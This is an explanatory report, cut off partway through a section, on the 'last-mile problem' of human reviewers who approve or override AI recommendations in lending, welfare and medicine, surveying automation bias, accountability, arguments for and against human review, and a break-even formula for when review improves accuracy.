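# Human judgment as the final step in AI-assisted decisions: the last-mile problem

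## What the last-mile problem is

Many organisations use software to score, sort or recommend, and then require a person to approve, change or reject the result. Banks do this with loan applications, hospitals with scans and welfare offices with benefit claims. The last-mile problem is that the quality of the whole process depends on this final human step, so even an accurate model does not guarantee a good decision. Whether the person improves on the model's recommendation or makes it worse depends largely on what they know, how much time they have, and whether their employer really wants them to disagree with the machine.

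### One application, step by step

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's software gathers her application form, her account history and a credit file from an outside agency. From these data, a statistical model predicts the chance that she will fail to repay, say 12 per cent. The bank's separate rule against lending to anyone above 10 per cent turns this prediction into a recommendation to refuse. An underwriter, the employee who judges credit risks, sees the recommendation on a screen and decides whether to lend. The bank then pays out the money or sends a letter of refusal.

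This chain from data to prediction to recommendation to decision to action is a decision pipeline. The underwriter is its final reviewer, the person whose decision or approval the bank needs before the recommendation takes effect. Shacklett (2020), in *AI decision automation*, describes lending this way, with the software assessing the application and an underwriter or supervisor making the final decision.

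By the time the underwriter sees an application, other people have already chosen which data to collect and where to set the cut-off. She may see only the word "refuse", with no sign that the applicant missed by two points. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the authority that oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, similarly argues that a recommendation already contains a series of intermediate choices, so a decision can be largely automatic even when a person formally takes it. But the person can also have a larger role. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) describes a bank manager in Kuala Lumpur who questions her lending model, flags suspect results and takes charge of correcting them, and whom regulators hold responsible for the model's mistakes. Her job could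 look the same on an organisation chart as that of someone who clicks "approve" all day.

### Four jobs for a person

All such arrangements are usually called "human in the loop," although they differ greatly. One way to tell them apart is by what happens if the person does nothing.

If she approves every case, nothing happens without her. The loan applicant simply waits.

When a person handles only the exceptions, the software settles ordinary cases alone and passes the unusual ones to her. The European Data Protection Supervisor gives the example of a welfare system that should pass a claim to an official when income records conflict with what the claimant declared, or when there is hardship that no document shows. Selective review means sending only some cases to a person, such as the uncertain or high-stakes ones. Companies use it too. Shacklett quotes the marketing researcher Yael Karlinsky-Shichor,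 who found good results when a model priced most of a firm's quotes and an expert salesperson handled the unusual ones. The arrangement works only if the system hands over the right cases. A system can register high uncertainty and still proceed, unless its designers have built in a way to stop.

A person who hears appeals reviews a decision after it has taken effect. She sees only the applicants who know they can complain and take the trouble to do it, and the refusal stands if she does nothing.

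A system that acts on its own keeps going until the person monitoring it intervenes. The safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had this job. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, she was watching a television show on her phone.

The last-mile problem arises mainly when people approve every case or handle exceptions, because in both roles the AI's recommendation has no effect until a person decides. Appeals and monitoring raise different difficulties, such as who complains and how long a person can stay attentive to a machine that rarely fails.

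A survey reported by S&P Global (2026) found that organisations most commonly let AI inform decisions and workflows while keeping people involved. Some companies have removed human reviewers altogether. Shacklett describes one, the life insurer Bestow, which left its underwriting decisions entirely to algorithms. Its head of product development argued that human underwriters can be inconsistent and biased, but accepted that the software would sometimes need correcting.

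### Where the phrase comes from

In telecommunications, the last mile is the wire connecting the network to a single home. Thousands of customers share the cost of a trunk cable, but only one uses the final wire, so it is expensive for what it carries. Delivery companies borrowed the phrase for the van trip from a depot to each customer's door. Ships and trains carry goods to the depot cheaply in bulk, but the van trip can account for about half the cost of the whole journey. The part of the metaphor that best applies to AI is that a faster trunk line does not help a house without a wire.

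In *The Last-Mile Problem*, Guszcza (2015), then chief data scientist at Deloitte's US arm, applied the phrase to predictive models. He observed that some predictions make the next step obvious. If a model predicts a high risk of heart attack, for example, the hospital sends the patient to intensive care. The next step is less clear with the models that several US states were using or planning, which identify parents likely to fall behind on child support. An enforcement officer can use such a score to decide whom to visit, but not to work out how to get that parent to pay. Guszcza's last mile is the gap between a model's prediction and the change in behaviour that its users want. He proposed closing it with behavioural science, for instance by asking the parent to sign a commitment card bearing a photograph of the children. He had no evidence that the card would work, and recommended randomised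 trials of such tactics.

Guszcza wanted to change the parent's behaviour, which is not quite the underwriter's problem. He connects the two when he remarks that organisations tend to leave the last step to the professional judgment of whoever uses the model. That judgment matters in his example of fraud detection because fraud scores produce many ambiguous results and false alarms, so an investigator has to work out what, if anything, a high score justifies.

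Gray and Suri (2019) used the phrase differently in *Ghost Work*, their book about the people who do small paid tasks behind services that look automatic. In one scene, which they imagined on the basis of their fieldwork, an Uber driver in Chicago has shaved off his beard, and his morning selfie no longer matches the photograph on file. Uber's identity check suspends his account, and software sends the two pictures to a woman at her kitchen table in Hyderabad. She must compare them before a timer runs out, or she earns nothing. She clicks "okay", and the driver collects his passenger. Neither he nor the passenger knows she was involved. Gray and Suri estimated that one in a hundred US Uber pickups, or roughly 13,000 a day, required such a check.

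They used "the last mile" to mean the gap between what software can do and what people can do, and they doubted that anyone would ever close it. Each advance in automation encourages companies to attempt something new, the software then fails in ways that nobody foresaw, and the companies hire people to deal with the failures. They called this the "paradox of automation's last mile": "the desire to eliminate human labor always generates new tasks for humans." In their account, any particular task is temporary, and workers move on once the software has learned it. Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026) go further in *No Last Mile*, treating evaluation, auditing and exception handling as a permanent part of production. If either account is right, final reviewers will still be needed when better models arrive, so their working conditions deserve attention. The woman in Hyderabad, for example,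 is a final reviewer handling an exception, and her pay depends on finishing within a time limit.

In medicine, the phrase came to mean putting AI into use. Coiera's *The Last Mile* (2019) divided the development of a clinical system into three stages. Developers gather and clean data in the first mile, build and test algorithms in the middle mile, and fit the algorithm into real clinical work and measure its effect on patients in the last mile. Coiera wrote that developers face the fact that AI "does not do anything on its own" only in this last stage. For example, researchers had shown that machine learning could read thyroid scans for cancer at least as well as people do, but doctors were already diagnosing and treating too much thyroid cancer, so there was no pressing need for a better detector. Coiera's last mile covers much more than one person's decision, but his warning also applies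 to that decision. An accuracy score measures how well the software does its task, and many other things have to happen before the outcome improves.

In *Bridging the “last mile” gap between AI implementation and operation* (2020), Cabitza, Campagner and Balsano adopted Coiera's idea and identified two gaps in the last mile. The first is human trust. Doctors may accept a system's output too readily, or reject good advice because they distrust machines, because it comes too late, or because it arrives among too many false alarms. The second, which they thought both developers and doctors neglected, they called machine experience: the difference between care as doctors live it and care as the records describe it. Studies they cite find errors in about 5 per cent of medical records, and specialists often disagree about how to label the same image. A model trained on such material inherits its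 faults. The quality of the final decision therefore depends partly on the quality of the original records, and a reviewer who checks a recommendation against the same faulty record will not notice the error.

Writers on business and law applied the phrase to the decision itself. Shacklett uses it for the final decision that follows the AI's analysis and recommendation. Artificial Lawyer's *Generative Legal AI + ‘The Last Human Mile’* (2022) argued for an expert at the end of legal work because a contract summary can look right and still omit the one clause that matters. More recently, the trade site VKTR quoted Tim Law, an analyst at the research firm IDC, on teams of AI agents, systems that carry out work themselves. Now that these teams can do most of a routine job, he calls the tasks that still need a person's authorisation or signature "last-mile". Often they need it because a law requires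 a person to answer for the result.

The term is still used in other ways. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* uses it for a cost problem, in which a firm may have too little use for a system to recover the cost of developing it. A 2026 article summarised by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard uses it for the redesign of a company around AI. Both uses concern whether an organisation gets any value from AI. The rest of this report uses "last mile" as Shacklett does, to mean the point at which a person turns a recommendation into a decision.

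Even in that sense, the metaphor can mislead. Ken Adams argued in *Thoughts on AI and “The Last Human Mile”* that a reviewer who wants to do more than trust the result can't just pick up where the machine left off. The reviewer has to repeat some or all of the machine's work, which takes the same expertise that the buyer of the software hoped to save on. Adams worked for a company with a rival approach to contract review, but the objection is a good one. How much it matters depends on the task. A person can compare two photographs of a driver in seconds without knowing how the software compared them, but a lawyer has to read the contract to find out whether a summary has left out an important clause.

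### What reviewers do with a recommendation

An override is a final decision that differs from the system's recommendation, as when the underwriter lends to the woman the software would have refused. The best reason for an override is private information, meaning relevant facts about a case that are available to the person but not to the system. For example, the applicant may have brought a signed contract for a better-paid job that starts next month, and the credit file has no field for it.

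People can also fail to override a system when they should. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The European Data Protection Supervisor cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell markedly on the images where the suggestion was wrong, and this affected experienced radiologists too.

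The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. For example, an underwriter might ignore software's scores after it badly misjudged one borrower, even though the scores are better than her guesses. Cabitza and colleagues call this kind of distrust "prejudice against the machine". The same reviewer can show both faults on different days, and observers often find it hard to tell either fault from good judgment.

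In other cases the fault lies with the institution. Nominal review, or rubber-stamping, is a human step that exists formally but almost never examines or changes the outcome. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to change the classification, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. An adviser in that position could have gone along with the algorithm without trusting it.

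### Correction, added error and delay

A final reviewer can correct a wrong recommendation or replace a right one with a wrong decision, and the review takes time whether or not she changes anything. Crootof and colleagues, quoted by the European Data Protection Supervisor, warn that a badly designed combination of human and software can give "the worst of both worlds", where human slowness delays the software and human bias undoes its consistency.

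Suppose a bank's software gets 900 of 1,000 loan applications right, and an underwriter overrides it in 60. If the software was wrong in 35 of those cases and right in 25, she corrects 35 errors and adds 25, so the bank ends up with 910 right decisions. If it was wrong in 25 and right in 35, the bank ends up with 890, fewer than with no reviewer, although she made the same number of overrides. Either way, all 1,000 applicants wait for her review, including the 940 whose result she doesn't change.

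## Why people are asked to make the final decision

Human review slows down every application and may add as many errors as it corrects, so it needs some justification. People usually offer four arguments: a reviewer makes decisions more accurate, gives the public someone to hold accountable, can treat an applicant as an individual, and is more likely than a machine to have her decisions accepted by applicants. One of these arguments can hold even if another fails. For example, a bank might still have reason to employ an underwriter who never improved on its software if it needed somebody to answer for its refusals.

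### Accuracy

AI systems make mistakes, and the editorial *Humans in the Loop* (Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, 2025) lists bias, missing context and a failure to recognise unusual cases among the causes. The argument from accuracy is that a person can spot some of these mistakes, so giving her the last word will reduce them.

The case of Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, is a strong argument for human review. She failed an automated background check and lost her chance of federal housing assistance. The check had flagged her in error, and this came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020), a law review article, retells the case from an account by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil.

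AI systems make errors, but whether a person can tell which results are wrong is an empirical question that has to be tested task by task. The case for giving a person the final decision also assumes that the reviewer won't reverse too many correct results, a premise its supporters often leave out. In Taylor's case, somebody caught one error, but we don't know how many correct refusals the same person would have reversed.

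An agency usually adopts a system because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to check its predictions. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one. In most of the research he reviewed, people overrode algorithms in the wrong cases, although child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did override many mistaken scores. His general claim seems too strong, because checking can be easier than predicting when the reviewer has information the software lacks. Whoever looked into Taylor's file, for example, only had to find out whether the flag was true.

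The volume of decisions is a separate problem. Clyde (2021) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, as Adams does, that reviewing every decision thoroughly would cancel the saving in labour. His example is content moderation on social networks, where software also chooses which posts the moderators see, so they cannot correct what it misses.

### Accountability

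Some argue that a person must make the final decision because somebody should have to answer for any harm it causes. Nobody can punish software, and it has no job or reputation to lose.

It is hard to dispute that someone must be answerable for an AI-assisted decision, but that person could be the head of the agency that bought the system or of the company that sold it. Holding the employee who clicks "approve" responsible requires a further argument, and it is fair to blame her only if she could have done something different.

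In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that a human operator who had little control over an accident often gets the blame for it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct gauge for the water, so they inferred its level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Newspapers reported human error and gave less attention to the instruments, or to the managers who had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

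Similarly, American news reports concentrated on the pilots after Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, leaving the controls to two junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that largely fly themselves. They failed to recover from a stall, but Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

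Soon after the Uber crash in Arizona, the local police chief suggested that the company was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's own automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving. The driver, who was looking down, was also partly to blame.

Operators sometimes escape blame when a machine fails. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians had no way of knowing about the malfunction, and that months of inquiry had already found the manufacturer at fault before the public heard of it. This suggests that a person is blamed when she can see and do just enough to look as if she was in control. A final reviewer is in that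 position because her name is on the approval.

Elish picked her accidents to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often this happens, and her operators were running machines rather than reviewing recommendations. In a closer example, Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of a clearly incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible. The chief himself said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. A detective who relied on it deserves a good deal of the blame if he knew that figure, but much less if nobody had told him.

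*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to plan a car journey with software. The software can offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the journey with her through repeated questions. With more exchanges, the driver has a larger part in the decision and learns more about how the software arrived at the route, but it becomes harder to say afterwards whose decision it was. The paper treats this trade-off as unavoidable. An employer may therefore struggle to find a reviewer who both understands how a result came about and can take sole responsibility for it.

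### Individual justice

Software that scores an applicant compares her with earlier applicants who resemble her. Many people object to this, however accurate the score is. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) traces this objection to an idea of individual justice, which requires an authority to assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve this idea. On this view, a person has to make the final decision if authorities owe people individual justice.

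An official can consider the purpose of a rule when a case does not fit it. Suppose a housing office stops a tenant's rent support after thirteen weeks away from home, with exceptions for people in hospital or prison. One tenant has slept at his neighbour's flat for fifteen weeks to look after her, because her carer died and nobody else would do it. The people who wrote the rule did not think of this, and there may be no earlier case like it. A model trained on past claims would probably treat him like everyone else who had been away for fifteen weeks. An official could ask what the exceptions are for, conclude that they protect people who have not really given up their homes, and keep paying him.

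Machines can now do some of this too. When Binns and Green were writing, most public bodies used scoring tools with a fixed set of inputs, but a current language model can read the tenant's letter and reason about the purpose of the exceptions. The stronger part of the argument today is about whether a public body should give a machine the authority to decide that one of the body's own rules should be set aside.

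Huq would first ask whether the official may make the exception at all. If the law lists every relevant fact in advance, the tenant's reasons make no difference, whoever hears them. If the law is looser, officials who apply it thousands of times tend to settle into patterns, which a model can learn. Huq also doubts the contrast between individual and statistical judgment, because people generalise too, and designers can give a machine facts about the individual.

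Huq does find one place where the contrast matters, using an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who hasn't looked, believes that the screen is blue because it usually is. His friend believes it because she has just walked past and seen it. If the screen turns out not to have been blue, the owner was merely unlucky, but the friend's mistake needs an explanation, such as poor eyesight. Unlike his evidence, hers depends on what actually happened. Huq thinks this is important when an authority decides whether someone did something wrong, since a penalty based only on statistics will not deter anyone. It matters much less for predictions, because nobody can yet see whether the woman at the bank will repay her loan, and so the underwriter has to generalise too.

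Huq also has doubts about who would use a right to a human decision. He imagines appeals coming both from people like Catherine Taylor, whom the system refused by mistake, and from "Elizabeth Taylors", whom it refused correctly. Wealth and social class may be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of the case, and the official has no easy way to tell honest claimants from the rest. Huq would rather improve the data or the model, so that the correction reaches people who never complain.

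These points are stronger objections to giving everyone an enforceable right than to having a person decide the tenant's case. Huq himself thinks machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical component, and whether looking after a neighbour excuses an absence is surely an ethical question. But such questions are hard to notice in a routine claim, and an official who sees only a score and the number fifteen will miss them just as a machine would. So Binns's argument is a good reason to employ somebody who hears from the tenant, but not somebody who just approves results on a screen.

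### Legitimacy

Public bodies need people to accept decisions that go against them. If claimants accept a refusal more readily from a person, an agency has a reason to have a person decide, even if that makes decisions no more accurate. The legal study *Proceduralizing control and discretion* links such acceptance to the meeting between official and citizen, which lawyers consider essential to feeling heard.

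People often dislike automated decisions. Green cites research in which participants considered such decisions less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, and found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. Protesters have carried signs that read "Families over Algorithms".

The wording of surveys on the subject may not match the conclusions people draw from them. Huq mentions a 2018 survey by the consultancy Accenture in which a majority of patients preferred in-person treatment by a doctor to virtual care. A patient could give that answer without any view on whether software should choose her treatment, since a video call with a doctor is also virtual care.

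Respondents also have to imagine the review. People who say they want a human decision are probably picturing an official who reads their file carefully. They might answer differently if they knew that the official had one minute to read it, or that the official's changes usually made decisions worse. A preference stated in advance also does not show how they would react to an actual refusal.

A community's actions are better evidence of what it wants than its answers to a poll. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective model for locating defective water pipes and went back to human judgment, which was right far less often. Some households presumably kept bad pipes for longer as a result. But even this doesn't show that residents wanted a person to decide, since they may have objected to the model sending diggers to other people's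 streets instead of their own.

Some people would rather deal with a machine. Users of the therapy chatbot Woebot have found it easier to talk to because they don't feel judged, and Huq suggests that welfare claimants, who face a good deal of stigma, might feel the same about an automated system.

The deeper problem with the argument is that a nominal reviewer may reassure people as well as a real one if they don't know the review is nominal. Clyde believes people want a human in the process so they can understand decisions, argue about them and have someone justify them. A reviewer who ticks boxes according to a company's policy can offer very little of that. Clyde would keep automated decisions out of high-risk settings until machines can deliberate with people on human terms.

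### Green's objection to oversight policies

Governments have written these arguments into policy, and Green thinks the resulting policies do harm. He collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in the public sector. Twenty-three were laws or bills, and eight were guidance from official bodies. The other ten were about controversial American tools that score criminal defendants or families reported to child welfare services.

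Twenty of the documents, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made solely by automated means. He argues that an agency can escape these restrictions by adding almost any human step, however superficial. Some of the twenty also let a person request human review afterwards, which has the usual drawbacks of an appeal.

Fourteen documents emphasise officials' freedom to depart from the algorithm. Green reads the research as showing that officials mostly use this freedom badly. The remaining seven documents call for "meaningful" human input. None defines this precisely, but together they suggest that a reviewer should be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. Green replies that most reviewers in high-stakes settings can already disagree. Explanations of how a system works sometimes make people trust it more when it is wrong, and automation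 bias persists after training.

Green argues that human oversight fails and, more seriously, makes flawed systems look safe enough to adopt. His example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias in the scores, but allowed judges to consult them in sentencing as long as the judges used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. He thinks the court should have asked whether COMPAS was good enough for judges to use at all.

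Oversight also lets an agency defend a system in two incompatible ways. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of its algorithm for assessing jobseekers. When critics objected, it called the same algorithm only a "second opinion" that a person would review.

Even a perfect human reviewer would not satisfy Green. Police could watch an entire city with a facial recognition system that never made a mistake, and he expects that reliable human checks would only make such a system harder to argue against.

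Green proposes that institutions justify both the algorithm and the human reviewer before using either. An agency would write a report showing that society should not ban the use outright and that the decision does not depend too heavily on discretion. It would also have to show that rigorous tests had found the algorithm accurate and fair enough for the stakes. If the plan relied on human oversight, the agency would need evidence that people could provide it. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public, who are quick to recruit, and then with the officials who would do the job. Once the system was running, the agency would record overrides and check them for racial disparities.

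The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. One model for this is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, which should know whether the reviewer it calls a safeguard actually works as one. The approval stage is less certain to work, because a council with a long agenda could approve such reports as routinely as a tired official approves recommendations.

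### Reviewers who work against the policy

*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the reviewer and the institution want different things. It describes an employment service in which policymakers choose an algorithm to recommend who should get training, perhaps to help groups with poor job prospects. Caseworkers in different regions then make the final decisions.

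If caseworkers can decide as they like, policymakers have no control over the outcome. Limiting overrides does not fully solve this. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that even when caseworkers may change only a small fraction of the recommendations, policymakers who ignore those changes can choose the wrong algorithm. A cautious policymaker can work out the most damaging changes caseworkers could make to each algorithm's recommendations, then choose the algorithm that does best under those conditions.

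They also ran a simulation using a well-known set of 506 records about housing in Boston. Their model classified the records as above or below the median price. It was rewarded for accuracy and penalised if its results depended on the share of Black residents or the property tax rate. The weights on these two penalties represented the policymakers' values. When the researchers allowed 1 per cent of the decisions (about five records) to differ, a wide range of other weights would have led to similar decisions. A reviewer who changed one recommendation in a hundred could therefore alter which values the decisions reflected.

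A good reviewer may unintentionally make the results depend more on sensitive attributes. This happened in another test, where simulated reviewers replaced some of the model's answers with the true ones, because the data contained that bias. When the records were split between two groups of reviewers, such corrections raised accuracy from 45 to 55 per cent but increased the penalty for the racial measure from 6.65 to 7.99.

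The simulation shows that a few overrides can matter a great deal, but no caseworkers took part, so it doesn't show how they would use overrides. Its model was right about half the time on a two-way choice, which makes it a poor stand-in for a working system.

It also assumes that the policymakers' values should win. If the policy is unjust, a caseworker who quietly works against it may be a claimant's best protection. Huq has doubts about a right to a human decision, but he allows that officials with some discretion can check lawmakers. He adds that a human role might slow the spread of lethal drones, though he thinks neither point can support a general right.

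### The case for removing the reviewer

If a system decides better alone than with a reviewer, the reviewer harms the people whose correct results she changes. Huq borrows the term "undue process" for a safeguard that costs money and increases errors, and he believes that human review often does both. For example, he cites a study of domestic violence cases which estimated that a model could cut the share of released defendants who reoffend from 20 to 10 per cent, although he notes that other researchers doubt whether anyone can predict violence by individuals.

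Huq's most familiar example is the US federal sentencing guidelines, which worked like a simple algorithm, though without a computer. Judges had to follow them until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. Sentencing differences between judges then grew, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. This is troubling, but it does not prove that judges made more errors, because nobody has a list of correct sentences to compare theirs with. The studies he cites of probation officers are more direct evidence, because the officers' overrides made predictions of reoffending less accurate.

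He would not keep even a narrow right of appeal for people who just miss a cut-off. Its supporters tend to count the wrong refusals that a reviewer would reverse and forget that the reviewer would also reverse some correct ones. In a welfare office, reversing a correct refusal gives money to somebody who doesn't qualify when it could have gone to a person in need.

Huq limits his argument to decisions that an authority makes in large numbers and for which it has good historical data. He excludes questions of cause and effect and decisions with an ethical component. Within those limits, he would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system that has sound training data and meets the usual industry standards. People would still design, test and audit the system, but nobody would approve its individual results.

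Green is much more suspicious of algorithms but reaches the same conclusion for one kind of case. He sorts decisions by how much discretion they need and how trustworthy tests have shown the algorithm to be.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
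| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, alone or with limited supervision | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

He accepts that too much human involvement could make decisions worse when the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. The life insurer Bestow evidently thought its underwriting was such a case.

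Without a reviewer, an institution depends much more on its audits. An auditor who examines thousands of results can find a pattern that an official with one file would miss, but the faulty decisions continue until she finds it. Huq replies to Catherine Taylor that one wrong result does not prove that anyone wronged her, because criminal courts also accept some mistaken convictions. The comparison is imperfect because a person convicted by mistake can at least appeal.

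## When a final human check can improve decisions in theory

Huq and Green agree that a reviewer can make a good system worse. How good the system must be for this to happen depends on the reviewer, and a short formula gives the threshold for yes-or-no decisions.

### The break-even error rate

Suppose the AI gets a share *e* of cases wrong. The reviewer overturns a share *s* of these errors and a share *f* of the correct outputs. With only two possible answers, overturning a wrong one always gives the right decision, and overturning a right one always gives a wrong decision. Her review therefore changes accuracy by

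*s* × *e* − *f* × (1 − *e*)

The first term is the errors she corrects, and the second is the errors she adds. Review raises accuracy only if *e* is greater than *f* / (*s* + *f*).

Take a reviewer who overturns 60 per cent of the AI's errors and 5 per cent of its correct outputs. Her break-even point is 0.05 / 0.65, an error rate of about 7.7 per cent. Her effect on 1,000 decisions looks like this:

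| AI error rate | Errors corrected | Errors added | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 40 | +8.0 points |
| 10% | 60 | 45 | +1.5 points |
| 4% | 24 | 48 | −2.4 points |
| 2% | 12 | 49 | −3.7 points |

The underwriter is equally skilled in every row, but as the AI improves, she has fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs that she could wrongly change. A bank that tested her with its old software and kept her on after an upgrade could therefore be making worse decisions than the new software would make alone, even if her work hasn't changed.

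At low error rates, how often she overturns correct outputs matters most. Even if she caught every error, she would do more harm than good at error rates below 4.8 per cent. To break even at a 2 per cent error rate while catching 60 per cent of errors, she could overturn no more than about 1.2 per cent of correct outputs.

In other words, more than half of the underwriter's overrides must be right, so her 60 overrides in the earlier example could either help or hurt the bank.

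The formula treats *s* and *f* as fixed, but in practice they probably change with *e*. Someone who rarely meets an error may look less carefully and catch a smaller share of them, but she may also come to trust the system and leave more of its correct outputs alone. If *s* fell to 30 per cent and *f* to half a per cent, the break-even point would drop to 1.6 per cent, and she would help again at an error rate of 2 per cent.

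The calculation also requires a known right answer. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have, so it cannot work out *s* and *f* from its own records. When there are more than two options, as in a medical diagnosis, a reviewer can spot an error and replace it with another wrong answer.

### When some errors cost more

So far every wrong decision has counted the same. Suppose instead that hospital software sorts scans into normal and suspicious, and a radiologist rereads those marked normal. Two per cent of these show a cancer. With the same *s* and *f* as before, for every 1,000 scans she rereads, she finds 12 of the 20 missed cancers and calls back 49 healthy patients for another test.

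The review lowers accuracy by 3.7 points, but few hospitals would object. For every 1,000 scans, it prevents 12 missed cancers and adds 49 needless recalls. Ignoring its own cost, the review is worthwhile if a missed cancer is more than about four times as bad as a needless recall (49 ÷ 12 ≈ 4.1). If a missed cancer is 20 times as bad, the benefit per 1,000 scans is equivalent to avoiding 191 needless recalls (20 × 12 − 49). The review would then be worthwhile as long as each reading cost less than about a fifth as much as a needless recall.

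The weighting makes the review worthwhile here because the software and the radiologist make different kinds of mistake. The radiologist calls back healthy people, while the software misses sick ones. If an underwriter and her software both tend to refuse good applicants, a wrongful refusal does the same harm whoever caused it, so the unweighted formula applies again. To justify review, an organisation therefore has to show that the errors its reviewers catch are worse than the errors they add, not just that the stakes are high.

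### Broken legs

A reviewer can correct an error only if something alerts her to it. Sometimes the output plainly makes no sense. In other cases, she has information the model lacks. In the standard example, which the psychologist Paul Meehl gave in the 1950s, a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

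A broken leg is an ideal reason for an override. The fact is certain, it almost settles the question, and the formula doesn't include it. Meehl thought people should depart from a formula only rarely. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) gives more ordinary examples. A judge learns things from dealing with the defendant and the lawyers, and a doctor may know of a disease that runs in the patient's family. The machine can have private information too, such as a patient's genome, which no doctor could read through.

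Relevant information does not always justify an override. Suppose a bank's software is wrong in 10 per cent of cases. In 10 applications out of 1,000, the underwriter learns something decisive, and the software is wrong in 9 of them. In another 100 she learns something milder, perhaps that a refused applicant has a brother who might help with the payments, and the software is wrong in 15. By overriding it in the 10 decisive cases, she corrects 9 errors and adds 1. If she also overrides it in the other 100, she corrects 15 errors and adds 85. The milder information does raise the chance that the software is wrong, from 10 to 15 per cent, but if all errors are equally serious, she should override only when the software is more likely to be wrong than right.

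The person making the final check can also count the same fact twice. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) describes a hiring manager who has some of the same information as the software, such as an applicant's CV, and some that the software lacks, such as what the applicant said in conversation. If an impressive CV has already raised the software's score, the manager should not raise it again for the same reason, but she may not know what went into the score. She may also prefer applicants she gets on with.

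*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves a more general limit. The theorem applies when a person and a machine each give a calibrated probability (events they rate at 70 per cent happen 70 per cent of the time) and a fixed rule turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no. Unless the rule in effect always follows the same party, it does worse in some situations than the less accurate of the two. One arrangement that can work is to let one party decide only the "obvious" cases, but high confidence alone doesn't make a case obvious. The professor's broken leg probably qualifies, while an underwriter's strong feeling about an applicant doesn't.

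The theorem covers rules that have to work in every possible situation. An organisation that has studied its own cases and staff can do better.

### Sending only some cases to a person

An AI's errors are seldom spread evenly across cases. Suppose it gets 20 of 1,000 cases wrong, and 16 of those errors are among the 100 cases where it is least confident. If the reviewer from the table reviewed all 1,000 cases, the system would make 37 fewer correct decisions than the AI alone. If she reviews only those 100, she corrects about 10 errors and adds about 4, so the system makes 5 or 6 more correct decisions than the AI alone, and she does a tenth of the work.

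To set up this kind of selective review, an organisation needs an estimate of how likely the AI is to be right in each case. It checks these estimates against past cases with known answers and adjusts them until they are calibrated. It then works out which cases people judge better than the AI, sends those to people, and leaves the rest to the AI.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, turned this into a method and tested it on fact-checking. They recruited 1,501 Americans online, and each judged whether 30 statements were true. Participants could search the web and saw the probability that each statement was true, as estimated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers then calculated how often people were right at each level of the estimate.

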